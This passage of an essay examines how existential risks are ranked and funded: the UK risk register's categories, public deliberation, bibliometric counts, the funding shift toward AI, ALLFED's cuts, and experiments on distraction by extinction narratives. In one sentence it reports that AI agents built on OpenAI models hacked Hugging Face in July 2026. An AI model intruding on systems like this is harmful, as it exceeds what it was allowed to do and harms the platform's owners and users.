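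These ratings are too coarse for existential risks. An earlier edition placed 89 risks on a matrix whose lowest likelihood band was less than 0.2%, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. If Ord's estimates are spread evenly over a century, the risk of existential catastrophe in five years is about 0.17% from engineered pandemics and about 0.005% from nuclear war. The matrix would give both the lowest likelihood rating and the highest impact rating, even though Ord thinks the first is more than thirty times as likely as the second.

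Asked about climate tipping points, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the government's risk register focuses on "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). The government considers slower "chronic" risks separately, partly to see how they might change the acute ones.

The government's 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis confirmed the chronic classification in his reply and said that the government kept all risks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a longer copy of the answer, he added that AI was part of a separate analysis of chronic risks and that the science department kept its own register of AI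 risks.

AI appeared in three documents, but the 2025 register did not list it among the acute risks, where readers could have compared it with a pandemic. Kuhlemann complained that existential risk researchers favor sudden dangers. The register does too, but AI is among the dangers it favors less. Separating acute from chronic risks makes sense for emergency services, but it could mislead anyone who reads the register as a guide to which risks matter most.

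### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want citizens from around the world to deliberate about the futures they prefer. Their best examples are citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended laws against ecocide and changes across many sectors. These assemblies showed that ordinary people can study a complicated risk and agree on serious measures, but they didn't have to decide whether climate change should come before pandemics or AI.

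Surveys have come closer to a ranking. In the 2026 study by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight social issues, but they didn't rank its possible causes. A government that followed such answers might spend little on preventing any of them.

Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on "psychic numbing" as one reason to be careful with quick answers. As a disaster grows, people respond less and less to each further increase in its size, so they may feel much the same about a hundred million deaths as about a billion. Cremer and Kemp answer that people who take time to deliberate often become more concerned and readier to act. But becoming more concerned about one danger doesn't necessarily help people judge how several compare.

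An assembly could focus on a question that expertise can't settle, such as how much worse extinction is than a disaster that most people survive. Specialists would supply the probabilities, and citizens could discuss and vote on the comparison, with some members speaking for future generations. Their answer would help a government choose between preventing extinction and preventing smaller catastrophes. It would be much less useful for ranking AI and engineered pandemics as causes of extinction, because that ranking depends mainly on the probabilities.

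## Have attention and money spread out since 2020?

Foundation grants and the field's publications allow a rough check on the fear that pluralism dilutes focus. If it does, AI and engineered pandemics should make up a smaller share of the work now than before the calls for pluralism began in 2021. The literature does cover a wide range of subjects, but it had started to broaden well before 2021. Meanwhile, funding has moved strongly towards AI.

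### What the field publishes

Jehn, Engler and colleagues counted and sorted the field's literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). Several of them work at CSER or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Luke Kemp is a co-author. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437.

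Software then linked documents that cite the same references and grouped the documents into clusters. References that many documents share counted for less. The researchers dropped documents with few or no links. After reading titles and abstracts, they also removed any cluster that most of the researchers judged irrelevant, such as papers on the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. They kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

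The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Until 2010, most of it dealt with basic concepts and governance. Work then spread more evenly across subjects, including a cluster on food security and resilience that began in 2015. AI now has the most papers, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although people have studied it for about as long as climate change.

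The pluralist statements can explain little of this broadening. The food cluster is six years older than *Democratising Risk*, and the clusters' shares have stayed fairly similar since 2010, with slightly more variety in the last few years. Pluralism may explain some of that recent variety, but young fields often branch out as they grow. Jehn and colleagues point to the same pattern in research on degrowth, which is about whether economies should keep expanding.

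The number of papers on a risk is also a poor measure of how highly researchers rank it. Some papers in the AI cluster argue that the danger is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention, while others deal with harms from today's systems. The search also misses relevant work that uses neither phrase. A paper on detecting deception in a language model may never mention existential risk, so the count probably understates the amount of AI safety research.

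The review supports the pluralists' complaint about who does the research. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom produce around 60% of the publications, and very few authors work outside the wealthy countries of the OECD. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, and the ten most prolific authors include no women. These figures combine all years, so they can't show whether the field became more diverse after 2021.

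A wider range of subjects has not necessarily brought in a wider range of people. The food security cluster broadened the field most after 2015, yet about 85% of its authors are men, and a small group wrote most of its papers. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology have nearly equal numbers of men and women. A funder who wants diversity in both subjects and people would therefore have to pursue each separately.

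### Where the money went

By Cremer and Kemp's count, AI had received about 59% of Open Philanthropy's combined giving to AI, biosecurity and global catastrophic risks by December 2021, and biosecurity had received about 30%. The foundation has since increased its spending on both, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

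The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, favors AI even more strongly. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies the 89 organizations the fund recommended for grants that year. The table compares the two funders.

| Funder and period | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all years to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 |
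| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion expected for the year | over $150 million so far | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | about 11 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 figures are multi-year totals that include some AI grants unrelated to existential risk, while the later figures are yearly commitments. We can't tell from them exactly when the balance shifted. But in 2024 alone Coefficient Giving committed almost as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had given in all the years up to December 2021, while its biosecurity commitments were less than a third of the earlier biosecurity total.

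If AI and engineered pandemics are equally tractable and returns to spending are logarithmic, Ord's 2020 risk estimates would justify spending about three dollars on AI for every dollar on engineered pandemics. Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2021 were below that ratio, and Coefficient Giving's recent commitments are well above it. Ord's figures alone can't justify the recent split, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model covers total spending by all funders and the foundation may have judged AI more urgent or easier to make progress on.

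The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives very little to existential risks other than AI and biosecurity. By the forum post's best estimate, 86% of the fund's 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. All other work on global catastrophic risks received about $161,000, less than 0.5%. The author had to judge what each organization does, mostly from its website, but even the lowest estimate for AI is 82%. The author looked less closely at earlier years, but had the impression that the fund used to give more to reducing nuclear risk and preparing for disasters of any cause.

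Coefficient Giving spreads its money mostly across worldviews. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI and biosecurity together received at most about two fifths. The rest went to causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and economic growth, as one would expect from worldview diversification.

Some funders still fund work on a broader range of catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's 2025 grants included money for research on how to end a nuclear war once deterrence has failed, and for journalism about AI.

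### Whether AI displaced other risks

A larger share of funding for AI could come from new money or from other risks' budgets. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation by a forum author, shows more money for AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same amount for other catastrophic risks. On those figures, the extra AI funding was either new or came from outside existential risk. A commenter couldn't reconcile this with the fact that ALLFED, CSER and GCRI, among the field's best-known organizations, had all shrunk. The author replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

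That omission matters for ALLFED. According to *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025), the fund had provided most of the organization's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less than expected because the fund's priorities had shifted towards AI safety. A later appeal, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, reports that ALLFED halved its programs and team in 2025. It attributes the shortage to a shift since 2024 by most funders of work on catastrophic risk towards AI and AI-driven biological risk. It adds that other donors were busy filling the gap in global health left by USAID, the American aid agency.

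ALLFED was asking for donations in these appeals, so it had reason to describe the shift starkly, but the breakdown of the fund's 2025 grants fits its account. AI displaced other work in this case, even though biosecurity spending at Coefficient Giving more than doubled in the same year. An organization that relies on one donor can lose half its staff while total funding for the field rises.

The variety in the published literature may not last. Jehn and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, before the cuts at ALLFED. Many of the most prolific authors work at ALLFED, GCRI or CSER, or used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute. Research takes time to publish, so papers on food and resilience may become scarcer several years after their funding ends.

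### Institutions that closed, shrank or changed course

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14 million by late 2021, and the commenter who listed the shrinking organizations noted that money was not the explicit reason it closed. The closure is hard to count for either side because the institute had been the home of the field's founding outlook, but Cremer also wrote her critique there, and Anders Sandberg belonged to it when he signed the pluralist statement.

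In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, shifted its work towards AI. This could affect how risks are ranked in practice as much as a grant does, because people who choose a career in AI safety are unavailable to other fields for years.

The institutions most sympathetic to pluralism have kept a broad agenda. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), by CSER researchers with Sandberg and others, is part of an effort to connect the field with the study of systemic risk (how failures spread through connected systems). That work continues the third wave's objection to sorting dangers by a single cause.

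GCRI's *Letter from the Executive Director* (2024) lists the war in Ukraine, tensions between nuclear-armed states, bird flu, climate change and AI as reasons for concern, but GCRI ended that year with its "smallest team ever". Baum's *2024 Annual Report* describes a fellowship program with three members. One worked on international peace and East Asia, another on links with the insurance industry and undergraduate education, and the third on building the field in Africa.

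These are much the kinds of work that pluralists asked for, but on a very small scale. GCRI and CSER both already worked on many risks before 2021, and nothing in their recent work suggests that they have moved people from AI to other subjects, a shift that might justify the critics' fear of dilution.

### The AI events of 2026

Events may have done more than arguments about method to change how people rank AI risk. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and well-being. In his March 2026 letter, he recalled that he had at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and he now thinks fast progress will most likely continue.

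Berger warned in the same letter that the foundation's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Later that year, Coefficient Giving expected to almost triple it. It explained that powerful AI might arrive within a few years and that organizations needed time to grow before a possible wave of new donations.

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, helped investigate the hack. Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended that the laboratory receive more than $70 million over two years.

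Events such as fast AI progress and the hack could lead people with quite different methods to move AI up their lists. Someone who ranks by expected loss might raise the probability of catastrophe, while someone who ranks by how soon a danger will arrive might expect it earlier. A researcher who distrusts subjective probabilities could study the hack as an actual security failure. But none of them would have to rank AI above nuclear war, because these events don't show how likely AI is to end humanity.

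The same developments also strengthen the case for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals* (2026) lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest new biological threats, along with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The foundation expected to spend over $100 million on biosecurity in 2026 and had passed $150 million with months left in the year. Progress in AI has therefore increased spending on the two risks that Ord ranked highest, but it hasn't settled how far apart they should be ranked.

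There is also some evidence of continuing disagreement. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) chose climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids as five of the biggest risks. They included no other risk from AI, though their views may have changed since the report came out in December 2025. Berger's change of mind is one person's, at a foundation that had funded AI safety since 2015, so it can't show that the ranking is settled for people who start from other methods.

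### Is attention a fixed sum?

Critics often argue that emphasizing existential risk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions whether each causes the next. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk produces hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation, the paper suggests, is that ChatGPT attracted investment and the faster development then made people worry more. Even if the talk increased investment, that wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from present harms.

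Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

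Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If attention were a fixed sum, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference the existential headlines made. A dash means participants weren't asked that question.

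| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. This matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, about three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

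The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the impact people expected from immediate harms. It just missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too. All groups in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

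So public concern about AI does not seem to be a fixed sum, at least shortly after people read a few headlines. But participants could give every harm the highest score, while a government that hires one more inspector for AI laboratories has to pay for the post somehow. Asking participants to divide 100 points of effort among the harms would test priorities more closely. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, but the main results in their article cover only AI's risks and benefits, so they don't show whether concern about AI reduces concern about nuclear war or pandemics.

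*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

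Researchers' time looks limited in the short run. In 2020 the number of new papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster of the bibliometric review stayed level or fell. Jehn and colleagues suggest that Covid led people to set aside other work on catastrophic risks. Grantmakers face a similar limit. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on its impact, so it could have money for a neglected risk but no one to assess the proposals. Berger acknowledges that the foundation also still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

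### How each side can read the record

People who favor concentration can find these figures somewhat reassuring. Pluralists published their criticisms, researchers studied a wide range of subjects, and the largest funder here still moved quickly towards the risks it considered most urgent. Futerman and colleagues had conceded that pluralism would slow agreement on priorities, but disagreement in the field did not stop this funder from acting. On this reading, pluralism in research did little harm because funders didn't apply it to their budgets. If they had, less money might have been available when AI began to advance faster than many of them expected.

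Pluralists can reply that the danger turned out to be concentration rather than dilution. They had warned in 2021 and 2023 about depending on a few funders, and ALLFED then lost half its team after one of those funders changed its priorities. ALLFED works on how to feed people if prevention fails. That work would be useful after a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption, however highly it had been ranked. If the present ranking is wrong, the field will have fewer people who can show why and fewer projects that would still help.

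The record doesn't show what would happen if funders adopted pluralism, since the two funders in the table never did. There is also no comparison case without calls for pluralism. ChatGPT appeared less than a year after *Democratising Risk*, and AI's share might have risen even faster if nobody had called for pluralism. The few institutions that favor pluralism are also so small that a few grants or departures can change their output.

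A better test would compare two funders of similar size, one that reserved fixed shares of its catastrophic-risk budget for several outlooks and one that followed a single ranking. The pluralist funder would probably give a smaller share to AI, almost by design, so comparing their AI shares would be less useful than comparing how well their projects worked, where that can be measured, and how quickly each funder moved its money when the evidence changed.
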